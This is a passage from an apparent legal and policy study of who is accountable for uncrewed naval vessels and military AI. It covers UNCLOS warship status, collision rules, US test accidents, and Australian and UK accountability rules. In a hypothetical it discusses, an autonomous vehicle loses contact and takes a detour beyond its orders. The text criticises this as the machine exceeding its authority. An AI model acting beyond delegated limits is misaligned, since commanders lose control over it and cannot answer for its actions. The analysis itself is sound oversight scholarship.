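When nobody is aboard, it matters who commands the vessel, because its legal status may depend on the answer. Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship by four features:

- It belongs to a state's armed forces.
- It carries external marks that show its nationality.
- A commissioned officer whose name is on the state's service list commands it.
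- Its crew is under regular armed forces discipline.

The United States has not joined the convention but accepts this definition. The requirements for an officer and a disciplined crew resemble those in a 1907 Hague convention on turning merchant ships into warships. They helped distinguish navies from privateers, the private ships that states had once licensed to attack enemy trade, and ensured that a state was responsible for what the ship did.

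Lawyers disagree about whether an uncrewed vessel can be a warship under Article 29, which describes a warship as "manned by a crew". On a strict reading, this means people on board, so no uncrewed vessel qualifies. On a functional reading, an officer ashore can command the vessel and a disciplined team can man it remotely, so the state still has a person to hold responsible. The 2022 edition of the US Navy's handbook on the law of naval operations takes the functional view. Others treat a small uncrewed boat as part of the ship that launched it, like a ship's boat or a torpedo. That is sensible for a five-metre craft that stays near its destroyer, but not for a 40-metre vessel that leaves port by itself.

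The functional reading seems the most convincing, since an officer with a working radio link may control her vessel more closely than a sleeping captain controls his. But it covers fewer vessels than navies might want. If the manufacturer's civilian staff operate the vessel, its crew is not under military discipline. If it sails for three days without a link, an officer arguably still commands it through her initial orders, but it is hard to say that anyone is manning it.

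#### Immunity

On the high seas, an uncrewed naval vessel should be immune from the jurisdiction of every state except its own, whether or not it qualifies as a warship. The convention gives this immunity both to warships and to other ships that a state uses only for non-commercial government service. The vessel must still count as a ship, which is doubtful for the smallest craft.

In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel took an American underwater glider, a small research drone, from the South China Sea. The United States said the glider was immune and demanded its return. China returned it within a week but said its sailors had picked up an unidentified device that might endanger shipping, so the dispute did not settle whether the glider was legally immune.

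Immunity stops foreign courts from judging the vessel. The flag state is still responsible under the convention if a warship or other non-commercial government ship causes damage to a coastal state by breaking its rules on passage.

#### The right to attack

Whether an uncrewed vessel counts as a warship matters more in war, because the traditional law of naval warfare allows only warships and military aircraft to exercise belligerent rights at sea, such as attacking enemy ships or stopping and searching neutral merchant ships. On the strict reading, an armed uncrewed vessel could not lawfully attack in its own right. A navy could reply that the vessel is only a weapon and that the officers who send it are making the attack, just as soldiers at a shore battery may fire a missile at an enemy ship. This argument is persuasive for a boat that carries explosives and destroys itself, but less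 so for one that fires missiles and returns to port. Searching merchant ships is impractical for an uncrewed vessel anyway, because somebody has to board them. The enemy may attack an armed naval vessel as a military target whether or not it counts as a warship.

The United States first used such boats in combat in July 2026. *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (Barrett, 2026) reports that US Central Command sent three Corsairs, uncrewed boats made by Saronic, against a submarine and ship maintenance facility in Iran. These were one-way attacks on a target ashore, so the argument that the boat is a weapon applies well. It is less clear who commanded them. *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (The Maritime Executive, 2026), citing the US Naval Institute, reports that the Corsair was not under Navy control. The captain's rule is a naval tradition, and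 another service or command that operates boats may not apply it the same way.

### Keeping a lookout from the shore

The international collision regulations apply to all vessels, including warships, and make no exception for uncrewed ones. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing" and by every other suitable means. Cameras and microphones may well satisfy this rule if an attentive person ashore monitors them, but it is doubtful that software alone can.

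Under Rule 2, the duty of good seamanship, a vessel's owner, master and crew must take the precautions that ordinary seafaring practice or special circumstances require, and they may depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger. An officer who sees a trawler behaving oddly can slow down before she knows what is wrong, but a vessel controlled by software will slow down only if the software's designers anticipated such behaviour or a person takes over.

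A collision on Lake Erie on 10 August 2024 led to unusually detailed findings on these duties. The uncrewed vessel was a civilian research craft, about 16 feet long, that belonged to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*, its pilot was working from home and had its navigation cameras switched off. The craft was in a hold mode, which brought it back whenever it drifted more than 150 feet from its position. A 45-foot recreational boat hit it at about 20 knots, slightly injuring the boat's operator.

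The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the craft had no proper lookout and was hard for other boaters to see. Only about a foot of its hull showed above the water, in three-foot waves, and its fibreglass probably returned little radar signal. The recreational boat had its radar switched off, which was legal for a boat of that size.

Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026) summarises the board's six recommendations. The board recommended that the manufacturer make the craft easier to see, that NOAA test whether other boaters can detect its vessels, and that the Coast Guard write national standards, because none existed for such vessels in US waters. It also recommended that NOAA match its monitoring to each vessel's actual level of autonomy, location and operating mode. This last recommendation is the most useful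 for navies, because even a vessel that is only holding its position depends on somebody to notice an approaching boat.

A further difficulty is that navies often want small vessels to be hard to detect. A low, dark hull with its tracking transmitter off may survive longer in war, but in peacetime the crew of a passing trawler may not see it in time to avoid it. The officer who orders the transmitter off should therefore have to arrange a better lookout.

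More continuous monitoring is possible. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026) reports that the US Coast Guard tested six 33-foot Saildrone vessels on the Great Lakes between April and November 2026. Human pilots were on duty around the clock in control centres across three time zones. With several centres, somebody has to record exactly when one pilot hands a vessel to the next, because otherwise each may believe the other is keeping the lookout.

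#### The code for autonomous merchant ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has been writing a code for autonomous cargo ships. It planned a voluntary version for May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032. While preparing the code, member states agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, however advanced its software, and that the master need not be aboard but must have the means to intervene. They also agreed that several masters may take turns during a voyage, with only one responsible at a time, and that one master may be responsible for several ships under certain conditions.

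The code does not bind navies, because the safety convention it supplements exempts warships, but it could still influence them. Companies that sell to both navies and merchant fleets may build to one standard. An investigator deciding what good seamanship required of a naval operator could reasonably ask what a merchant operator would have done. A navy could also adopt the rule of one master at a time, which is stricter than many military arrangements for sharing control.

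### Who is in charge in the US Navy

The Department of the Navy (2021) published a science and technology strategy for "intelligent autonomous systems", which it defines as the combination of autonomy, artificial intelligence and uncrewed craft. The fourth of the strategy's nine goals is to establish leadership and governance. The department promises to assign accountability and responsibility for the strategy's objectives, but this covers delivering the research and equipment and does not establish who is responsible if a vessel hits a trawler.

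The strategy also lists as a myth that ethics requires constant human control of these systems. It instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgement", the same standard as Directive 3000.09, which covers any weapons aboard. A commander may be able to meet that standard before the vessel leaves port, but the collision regulations require a lookout throughout the voyage.

The US Navy gives command of small uncrewed vessels to the head of a unit, so each boat doesn't need its own captain. Lieutenant Sarah Weinstein is the first commanding officer of Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 32, whose sailors include the first enlisted specialists in robotics warfare. The division uses the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot boat made by BlackSea Technologies. Operators can control the boats one at a time or as a swarm, and can steer them by hand or have them follow a target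 by radar, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). In July 2026 the division drove a GARC carrying explosives into a decommissioned warship off Hawaii while a second GARC filmed the strike.

This is reasonable for 16-foot boats that the Navy is willing to lose, but it will be harder to defend for bigger ones. A medium uncrewed vessel can sink a fishing boat by running into it. Defense News' *US Army tests autonomous boats during Philippine exercise* (2026) reported that the Navy expects to have more than 30 medium uncrewed vessels by 2030, up from about four in April 2026. Seck (2026), in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*, reported in October that one was deploying for the first time.

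The person controlling an uncrewed vessel from a remote operations centre is not necessarily in command of it, just as a helmsman is not necessarily in command of a ship. The unit's commanding officer is responsible for training the operators and deciding who stands watch, but a task force commander in another ocean may decide where the vessel goes and how much risk to accept. On a crewed ship, the captain is responsible for training and watches, and the task force's orders also go through him, so he can refuse to take the ship somewhere unsafe. An uncrewed vessel needs an officer with the same power to refuse, and the Navy should name that officer in the orders for each voyage.

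Responsibility for developing the vessels has also been unclear. Navy officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that the lack of formal responsibilities caused inefficiency and confusion, according to GAO's *Navy's Robotic Autonomous Systems*. The Maritime Executive's *GAO* reported that in late 2025 the Navy put about 200 projects from 25 offices under a single acquisition executive. This gives suppliers and auditors one office to deal with but doesn't change command at sea.

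#### The 2025 test accidents

An accident during a test in California shows how hard it can be to identify the person responsible. On 23 June 2025 a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, and rescuers pulled the boat's captain from the water. The Navy's preliminary finding was that the vessel had received "an inadvertent command", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The Navy stopped the activity for a safety review and added new procedures. It did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision Off California* attributes the command to a human participant, but the Navy's published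 statement does not.

In July, a Saronic boat stalled during another test. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a BlackSea boat hit it at speed and rode over its deck. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report, cites one anonymous person with direct knowledge who attributed both accidents to software failures combined with human error. The problems included communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon's innovation unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software. The Pentagon did not comment on the cause of the accidents or on the pause.

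If the anonymous account is right, the fault lay partly in how two companies' products worked together, and neither company may feel responsible for that. These boats also behaved less predictably than Pyle's argument assumes. The Fitzgerald's captain lost his command, but the accounts of the two test accidents name no officer who was held responsible. The Navy dismissed the admiral who ran its drone-boat procurement office, but because of an inspector general's findings on a complaint against him. It may be right not to end careers over test accidents, since tests are meant to find faults. But the support boat's captain was in real danger, and the public still does not know who had control of the vessel that capsized his boat.

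### A collision with nobody aboard

Suppose the 40-metre patrol vessel is returning to port at night with its weapons switched off. A lieutenant ashore is operating it and two others like it. Her mission commander assigned her all three and chose a route through a fishing ground. A private company wrote the navigation software, and a certifying office approved it.

A trawler approaches from starboard, so the patrol vessel must keep clear. The software misclassifies the trawler as an anchored ship, calculates that the patrol vessel will pass safely and holds course. Two minutes before impact, it corrects the classification and alerts the lieutenant, but she is dealing with an engine fault on another vessel and sees the alert 50 seconds later. Her command takes another 10 seconds to arrive, which leaves one minute, and the vessel needs 90 seconds to turn clear. It hits the trawler and two fishermen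 drown.

The lieutenant missed the alert, but she had only 20 seconds to respond, and another vessel also needed her attention. The Navy could fairly punish her if she had muted the alarm or left her desk, but there is little reason to blame her if she was doing the work her orders gave her. Nobody would expect the officer of the deck on a destroyer to navigate two other ships at the same time.

The mission commander is the nearest equivalent of a captain, and under naval tradition he would probably lose his post whatever the inquiry found. His criminal liability would depend on what he had reason to know. If the certificate allowed one operator to supervise only two vessels near fishing boats, he ignored a written limit, and dereliction of duty would be a plausible charge. If the certificate allowed three, he could say he relied on the experts. If he had asked for a second operator and a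 superior had refused, the superior should answer for the shortage, much as three levels of command did after the Fitzgerald collision.

The certifying office could have found the problem. Its testers knew the alert time, the radio delay and how long the vessel takes to turn, so they could have calculated that an operator would have 20 seconds to respond and tested whether someone supervising three vessels could do so. A 2019 article from the U.S. Naval Institute recommends fixed limits that people can check, such as a maximum speed whenever the software cannot confirm that the water ahead is clear. That limit would not have saved the trawler, because the software assigned high confidence to a wrong assessment for most of the approach. A requirement to alert the operator to every vessel within three miles at night might have saved it, but would also have produced many more alarms. The officials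 who chose between those risks were never in the chain of command at sea, so they are the least likely to face discipline.

The company's responsibility depends mostly on what it told the Navy. If its last update delayed the alerts to reduce false alarms, and the Navy accepted the delay after the company explained it, the Navy is responsible for that choice. American law generally protects a military supplier from liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier disclosed any dangers known to it but not to the government. A company that did not disclose the longer delay would risk losing that protection. The Naval Institute article raises the question of whether software developers will appear at a court-martial when their system makes a grave error. As civilians they normally would not, so the Navy's main sanctions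 would be to make a claim under the contract or stop buying from the company.

The fishermen's families would have trouble suing in their own country, because the vessel is immune from foreign courts. They could sue the US government in an American court under the Public Vessels Act, but only if their own country would let Americans bring a similar claim. The judge would apply the collision regulations to both vessels and could order the government to pay without deciding which of its officers was most at fault.

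## How Australia spreads control across a weapon's life

The decisions that mattered most in the hypothetical trawler collision were made during the patrol vessel's design, testing and certification, long before the lieutenant missed her alert. Australian policy concentrates on these earlier decisions. It treats human control of a weapon as the combined effect of many choices, starting with what the government buys and ending with a review of how crews used it. In principle, a machine could then fire without anyone approving the shot, because people would already have set its limits. The danger is that responsibility would be spread across so many offices that an inquiry would find nobody accountable for the result.

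The Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel already in use, is a good test case. The Sydney company Ocius builds it, and it runs on sun, wind and waves, so it can stay at sea for long periods. *Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023) describes how it crosses the ocean by itself, with a remote operator taking over when it has to avoid a collision or needs other human oversight. It is not a weapon, but Australia's rules on AI also cover unarmed systems, and a vessel that does very little for days on end is hard to supervise.

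### The Navy's strategy to 2040

The Royal Australian Navy's *RAS-AI Strategy 2040* covers robotics, autonomous systems and artificial intelligence (RAS-AI). Vice Admiral Michael Noonan, then Chief of Navy, issued it after the government updated its defence strategy in July 2020. Australia's maritime jurisdiction covers more than 10 million square kilometres, and the Navy cannot maintain a presence across it with crewed ships alone. It expects uncrewed craft to extend its reach and keep sailors out of danger. It also wants to work more closely with the other services and allies, and to help people who have too much data to read make better decisions. Another aim is "sovereign control", meaning that Australia can trust and govern the data and algorithms directing its machines.

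The Navy divides the work into four lines of effort:

- People: train operators, technicians, data specialists and testers, and teach every commander the basics of autonomous systems.
- Discover: carry out research with universities, companies and Defence's own scientists.
- Develop: design and experiment with new systems, and demonstrate them in a series of exercises called Autonomous Warrior.
- Deliver: test the systems, keep upgrading them and make sure that they comply with the law.

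The main rule on responsibility is that "Human Command must maintain responsibility for RASAI decision-making." The glossary defines command as the authority to decide what subordinate forces are to achieve, and control as coordinating forces to achieve it. The Navy's model is human command and machine control. For example, an officer might order six Bluebottles to watch a strait for a month, and software would decide which craft covers which part.

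This model does not guarantee that anyone is watching the machine while it operates. The glossary lists the familiar human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop arrangements, but also "Human Starts The Loop", in which a person sets the limits, starts the machine and does nothing more.

The strategy is firm on law but less specific on ethics. The Navy will not deploy a weapon that it cannot use in accordance with Australia's legal obligations, and its other systems must also be able to operate lawfully. On ethics, the Navy wants its systems to reflect Australian values and its training to teach operators to "trust but verify". The phrase reflects concern about automation bias, but the strategy sets no test of how often operators verify.

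#### Offices and omissions

Warfare Innovation Navy, the branch that leads on new technology, runs experiments, deals with industry and allies, and helps projects obtain assurance for their AI. The Maritime Warfare Centre leads testing and evaluation. The Navy works with Defence's lawyers on compliance. Data owners are responsible for their data in the first instance, and the strategy proposes a uniformed Chief Data Officer to manage the Navy's data as a whole.

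All of these jobs concern development, testing or data. The strategy names no officer who commands an uncrewed vessel at sea, chooses its type of control or answers for an accident. It predicts that operators will direct and monitor teams of machines, but sets no limit on how many one operator may supervise. A 20-year strategy need not settle every appointment, and other naval orders may cover some of this. But an inquiry would need to question a particular person, and the term "Human Command" does not identify one.

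The most serious omission concerns software updates. The Navy wants to upgrade hardware and software continually, which it calls "evergreening", and to put new uncrewed craft into operation within days. The strategy foresees operators reprogramming a system during a conflict because an enemy is trying to undermine it. It acknowledges that somebody must then validate the change quickly, but does not say who.

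### The "system of control"

The strategy bases its account of lawful weapons on a paper that Australia had already given to the states discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva. Before the 2019 talks, the Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva's statement *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* called a ban on autonomous weapons premature. Australia asked the other states to look at how modern militaries exercise human control in practice. For the 2019 talks, it then submitted a working paper that Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* lists as *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

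In *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, Sanders (2024), a legal scholar who served in the Australian Army, uses a soldier's rifle to show that a good deal of control exists before the soldier pulls the trigger. The government decided to acquire the rifle, testers confirmed that it performs as expected, and somebody checked that its expected use is legal. The soldier knows its limits and how to use it, and orders restrict when he may fire. An autonomous weapon would go through the same kind of process, with stricter controls at the early stages to make up for weaker ones at the end.

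Sanders counts nine stages. The table sets out the main steps from start to finish. It lists the responsible parties named in the Navy's strategy and a later Defence policy on AI. Where neither document names anyone, it follows ordinary military practice.

| Stage | What people control | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic direction | What the forces should acquire, and broadly what for | The government |
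| Design and acquisition | Limits built into the weapon, such as situations in which it cannot fire | The official in charge of the programme, such as a capability sponsor or design authority |
| Testing | Whether the weapon performs reliably in the conditions it will meet | For the Navy, the Maritime Warfare Centre |
| Weapon review | Whether international law would prohibit some or all uses | Defence lawyers advise, but neither document names the official who signs |
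| Training | Whether operators understand the weapon and its weaknesses | The official in charge of the system at that point |
| Rules of engagement and targeting directives | Where, when and against what a force may use the weapon | The commanders who issue them |
| Use | Whether to send the weapon on this mission | The commander who sends it, and the operators for what they do |
| After-action evaluation | What went wrong, and what to change at the earlier stages | Neither document names an office |

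Sanders writes that because people exercise so much control in the early stages, a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it. Judging proportionality, for example, means deciding whether expected harm to civilians is excessive, which depends on the target's military value at that moment and on who is nearby. A programmer cannot reduce this to a formula, so designers could program the weapon not to attack whenever nobody can assess those factors properly. It might attack a warship in open ocean but hold fire near a port.

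#### Standards that depend on each other

Such a restriction needs a standard, and Australia had not set one when Sanders wrote. Testing a bullet means counting how often it hits a target at a given distance. For an autonomous weapon, somebody must also decide how reliably the software has to recognise a permitted target and how reliably it has to abort when something else enters the blast area. Sanders regards these as policy decisions about acceptable risk and leaves them to Australia.

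The Australian Defence Force's Directorate of Operations and International Law brought experts from eight states to Sydney in April 2024 to discuss how to conduct legal reviews of autonomous weapons, according to barnoldlaw's *Weapons* (2024), a blog post that quotes the meeting's report. It was the second such meeting in just over a year.

The stages also depend on one another, so a change at one can undermine a decision made at another. Suppose a weapon's software mistakes one civilian boat in 100 for an enemy. Testers accept this because trained operators catch nine out of ten such mistakes, so the weapon would attack only one civilian boat in 1,000. Later, a commander who is short of staff has each operator supervise twice as many weapons, and the operators catch only half of the mistakes. The weapon now attacks one civilian boat in 200, five times the rate the testers accepted. The software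 has not changed, and the commander may never have seen the figure the testers relied on.

Sanders warns that each participant may assume that legal compliance is someone else's responsibility, and that accountability becomes diffuse when the system fails. She also notes that the system of control mostly describes what a modern military already does. This makes it easy to adopt, but a force could claim to comply without doing anything new about autonomy. Both criticisms are persuasive. The approach is based on a sound premise, that the last person to handle a weapon often has the least influence over its errors, but it has to include a named person responsible at every stage and a rule about what each must tell the next.

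### Defence's rules on AI

Australia's defence scientists had tried to make this more practical with *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a report that Devitt co-wrote and that grew out of a workshop in Canberra in 2019. It asks project teams five questions:

- Responsibility: who is responsible for the AI?
- Governance: how do people control it?
- Trust: what grounds are there for trusting it?
- Law: how can the force use it lawfully?
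- Traceability: how does it record its actions?

The method comes with a checklist, a matrix for recording ethical risks and a more formal assurance plan for larger projects. A team applying it to the Bluebottle would record, for instance, who decides what the craft reports to its operator and whether an investigator could reconstruct a night at sea from its log. But the method was advice from researchers, and project managers were not required to follow it.

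The newer policy, the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), is stricter. The department posted it online in March 2026. It applies to the armed forces, the department itself and the Australian Submarine Agency, and covers both weapons and office software from research to decommissioning. Use of AI must be lawful, follow principles that include reliability and explainability, and have controls in proportion to the risk.

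#### The Accountable Officer

The policy's most useful rule requires every AI-enabled function to have an Accountable Officer, an identifiable Defence official who is accountable for its actions, decisions and outcomes. The role passes to a different official as the system moves through its life, for example from acquisition into service. Before handing over, the outgoing officer must document, accept and communicate the system's risks, limitations and controls. Defence must also document the transfer. An officer who delegates authority down the chain of command remains accountable, and everyone else involved remains accountable for their own contribution.

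This addresses Sanders's concern fairly directly. If the testers in the earlier example had recorded that their one-in-1,000 figure assumed a certain number of weapons per operator, the incoming officer would have had to learn this before taking over. The Accountable Officer must also choose a suitable control model, such as a human in the loop, and ensure users are properly trained.

The policy may name the wrong person as accountable for a failure at sea. Its examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who develop and maintain equipment and would not normally send a vessel on a particular mission. An inquiry into a bad order could therefore start with an official in Canberra who knew nothing about the mission, although the commander would still be accountable for the decision.

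The policy requires staff to seek legal advice at the earliest opportunity on whether an Article 36 review is needed and at which stages, but it does not set up its own weapon reviews. This allows a second review after a major update, though no rule specifies how big the update must be.

The policy uses "must" throughout, so it is more than advice, but it is not legislation and sets no penalty for breaches. An officer who ignored it would presumably face ordinary military or public-service discipline. Parliamentary committees, the Auditor-General and other outside bodies can examine what Defence does, and the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre develops ways to monitor compliance. So far, the policy assigns responsibility more clearly than it establishes accountability. It calls people "accountable" but does not say who would ask an Accountable Officer to explain a failure or what could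 happen to the officer afterwards.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes software to enforce these rules. A registry would record each system's Accountable Officer and the authority that officer had delegated. A handover would take effect only when the registry recorded it, and nobody could pass on more authority than they had. The system would also check each planned action against its orders and log the result.

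Such records would be very helpful to an investigator, particularly if an officer had changed posts shortly before an accident. But the authors are proposing their own product, and they list testing it among the open questions. Even a perfect log would leave the hardest judgement to people, because it can show that an officer accepted a risk but not whether she was right to do so.

### Meaningful human command

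Meaningful human control requires people to be able to stop a weapon. An operator can't stop a vessel that has lost its radio link, and may not be able to stop one that acts in milliseconds. Some Australian researchers therefore argue that responsibility should depend on command. A person would have to decide properly what the machine may do, but would not have to supervise it constantly. Two versions of this idea differ in how much the person decides beforehand.

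#### Deciding in advance

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, models the "advance control directive" on the advance care directive, which patients use to decide which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to speak for themselves. A commander would use the control directive to decide what an autonomous system may and may not do while she cannot intervene.

She would prepare for this in simulation, at a speed that suits people. Engineers would slow down a fast system, such as a missile defence, so she could examine each decision. For a slow system like the Bluebottle, they would compress weeks of patrolling into a session short enough to hold her attention. For a swarm, they would need a way to break the collective behaviour into parts she could understand.

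According to Devitt, the commander is responsible only if she decided freely, knew the relevant facts and was capable of the task, which includes reasoning about probabilities and hypothetical situations. If her staff hid a fault to get her signature, signing would not make her responsible for it. Without these conditions, the directive could become a way to find someone to blame. Devitt uses the term "cooked apples" for otherwise sound soldiers who take the blame even though the decision system around them left them no real choice.

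Devitt uses "command responsibility" in a looser sense than the criminal doctrine, since a commander who signs a directive is responsible for their own decision.

Devitt acknowledges the main objection, which also comes from the medical comparison. Research has found that advance care directives often make no difference to the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and patients cannot foresee every situation. She replies that a machine is easier to plan for, since designers can limit what it does, whereas patients may change their minds. That is true of the machine, but its directive must also anticipate the weather, the enemy and other vessels. Directives seem most suitable for systems with few possible actions, such as a surveillance craft that can watch, report, move or wait.

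#### Delegating as to a subordinate

The other version comes from mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose and limits of a mission and subordinates decide how to carry it out. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose extending this to machines. They argue that meaningful human control amounts to micromanagement, which wastes the speed of autonomous systems and fails when an enemy jams the communications link.

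They admit that the comparison with a human subordinate is imperfect. Drawing on earlier work, they conclude that mutual trust does not apply to a machine, that a machine can handle risk acceptance, and that principles such as shared understanding and disciplined initiative apply only in some contexts.

The main example is a fictional ground vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital during a battle. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. It must notify him, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only workable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message fails, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the decision partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches surgery.

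Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success for mission command, and the vehicle's choice was sensible. But once contact was lost, the vehicle had more authority than its orders had given it, and its choice was approved only afterwards. If the soldier had died on the detour, the commander could have said that he never agreed to it. Under the US Directive 3000.09, a weapon that could not keep within its limits would have to stop or ask its operator. Stopping is usually the safer choice for an armed vessel, but during a rescue it could be fatal.

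#### Whether a team can answer

Hepworth and colleagues argue that there is no responsibility gap, because somebody always decided to deploy the system and a chain of people led to that decision. They would ensure accountability through team-based controls and norms at the level of the whole military unit.

Pointing to a chain of people is a weak reply to Matthias and Sparrow, who doubted that those people had enough control to deserve the blame. Team checks can prevent errors, since a medic may notice something a commander misses. But nobody can court-martial a unit, and if its members share the blame equally, each may receive only a reprimand or no punishment.

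A more basic difference from ordinary mission command is that only the commander can answer for a machine that exceeds its orders. A lieutenant who exceeds hers can explain herself and face punishment, so she and her commander may both answer for the mission. With a machine, the commander should therefore take on the subordinate's share of responsibility as well as her own, which gives her good reason to delegate less to it than to a lieutenant. The problem gets worse if the machine can split up its mission and pass the parts to other machines, as Hepworth and colleagues allow.

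Australian military doctrine, which they quote, offers a better answer than the unit because it lists responsibility, authority and accountability among the things a commander has. On that basis, the team provides the assurance and the commander answers for relying on it. Devitt's directive makes this easier to enforce because it records what one person decided and knew at the time.

### A boat that nobody reported

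Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel should help a stranded boat if doing so would reveal its own position. Suppose a Bluebottle is on a 30-day patrol off northern Australia with orders to stay hidden. It detects about 200 vessels a day. To avoid overwhelming the operator, its software reports the ten that look most unusual and logs the rest. One night it passes a fishing boat with a dead engine and four people aboard. The software treats slow drifting as normal for a boat that is fishing, so it logs the contact without alerting the operator, and the boat sinks two days later.

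The operator never saw the contact, so there is little reason to blame her. In Hepworth and colleagues' version, the Bluebottle followed its commander's intent to watch the area without being noticed. The unit would be responsible for the failure, and each member could reasonably say that distress calls were not part of the mission.

The commander's position would be harder to defend under Devitt's version. Devitt holds that commanders must take responsibility for inaction, and that advance planning is as much about what a system will not do as what it will. A proper directive would have covered people in distress. The commander would have to defend a decision to stay hidden regardless, or explain why she had never considered the question.

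The commander's defence would depend on what others had told her. The Accountable Officer's records should show whether anyone had tested the filter on drifting boats. If they showed that nobody had, and the commander knew it, she took the risk herself. If the records included the gap but her training did not, the Accountable Officer failed in the duty to prepare the system's users.

Now suppose the filter had worked properly until the twelfth day, when an update made it less likely to report slow vessels. The system kept the same Accountable Officer, so the policy did not require a handover of risks. The policy requires controls at every stage, but it does not specify who approves an update to a vessel already at sea. The official who released the update remains accountable for her contribution, even if she has since changed jobs, but the policy does not specify who would call on her to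 explain it.

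## How the United Kingdom names officers for AI risk

Britain appoints one senior officer for AI in each part of its defence establishment, such as the Royal Navy or the agency that buys equipment, whereas Australian policy gives every AI function its own Accountable Officer. Britain also sends the riskiest projects to senior civil servants or ministers for approval. Each senior officer makes sure that their organisation has proper ways of managing AI risk, but does not test systems, certify them or decide where they operate. If an uncrewed British vessel caused harm, an inquiry would still have to identify who ran the project and the mission.

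### From principles to a directive

The Ministry of Defence published its Defence AI Strategy on 15 June 2022, aiming to make itself and the armed forces an "AI ready" organisation. The ministry's companion policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), contains five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. The ministry developed them with the government's data-ethics unit, according to *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022). The responsibility principle requires the ministry to establish clearly which people are responsible for an AI system and how they control it throughout its life.

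That gave a project manager little to act on. In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence issued more detailed rules in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The directive uses "must" for what staff are required to do and "should" for what is only recommended. As well as weapons, it covers planning tools, personnel software, and software that recognises objects in surveillance images. A program that proposes targets needs a risk rating and an approval in Britain, though it would probably not go to senior review in the United States.

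The ministry admits that in many ways the directive is an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools do not exist yet. Teams that cannot comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply later. But the ministry must not use AI at all if nobody can check the system well enough and that uncertainty creates too much risk.

### Who owns the risk

Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, or RAISO. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) mention "AI Ethics Senior Accountable Officers", apparently an earlier name for the same role. The new title better fits the job, which the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the RAISOs' first year, describes as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical".

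The senior responsible owner, the official in charge of a project, remains responsible for most risks and must inform the RAISO if the project is medium or high risk. Duty holders, whose role predates the directive, remain personally responsible for keeping the danger to life from military activities within acceptable limits, but the directive states that the behaviour of an AI system is "not solely the responsibility of the operator or the duty holder". Each organisation's board must send the ministry's second permanent secretary, one of its most senior civil servants, an annual statement on AI ethics with evidence that auditors can check.

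The approval a system needs depends on its ethical risk rating, which combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A central body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, which may delegate the decision |

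The ministry's AI policy unit gives special attention to projects that use AI to apply physical force, or that use it in novel or contentious ways. UK policy has no equivalent to the US directive's exemption for defensive weapons. British officials would have to rate the escort version of the hypothetical American vessel by the harm it could do, as they would any other system. This seems a better starting point than asking who selects the target, although it depends on an honest rating.

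### A mine-hunting boat goes through the process

Suppose the Royal Navy wants software for an uncrewed boat that tows a sonar over the seabed. The software sorts sonar contacts into possible mines and harmless objects, such as rocks and lost anchors. A sailor on a nearby mother ship examines the possible mines and looks through the contacts classed as harmless. After the search, her commander opens the channel to merchant ships. The software is only a decision-support system, but if it misses a mine, a tanker could sink.

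The project team first has to rate that risk. The directive bases the rating on residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard is in place and works as intended. Without safeguards, the team might rate a missed mine as severe, which would send the project to the second permanent secretary for approval. Once the team counts the sailor's check of the dismissed contacts as a safeguard, the rating falls to moderate and the Navy itself can approve the software.

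That is reasonable only if the sailor would catch enough of the missed mines, and the directive does not specifically require anyone to measure this. The team must involve users in testing, so it could easily measure this by hiding known mines among the dismissed contacts. If it skips that test, the safeguard that kept the project away from senior officials may be no better than the Patriot crew's check in Iraq.

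The directive then requires evidence at each stage. For the boat, the main items would be these:

| Stage | Evidence or decision |
|---|---|
| Start | Legal advice, the ethical risk assessment and the name of the organisation's RAISO |
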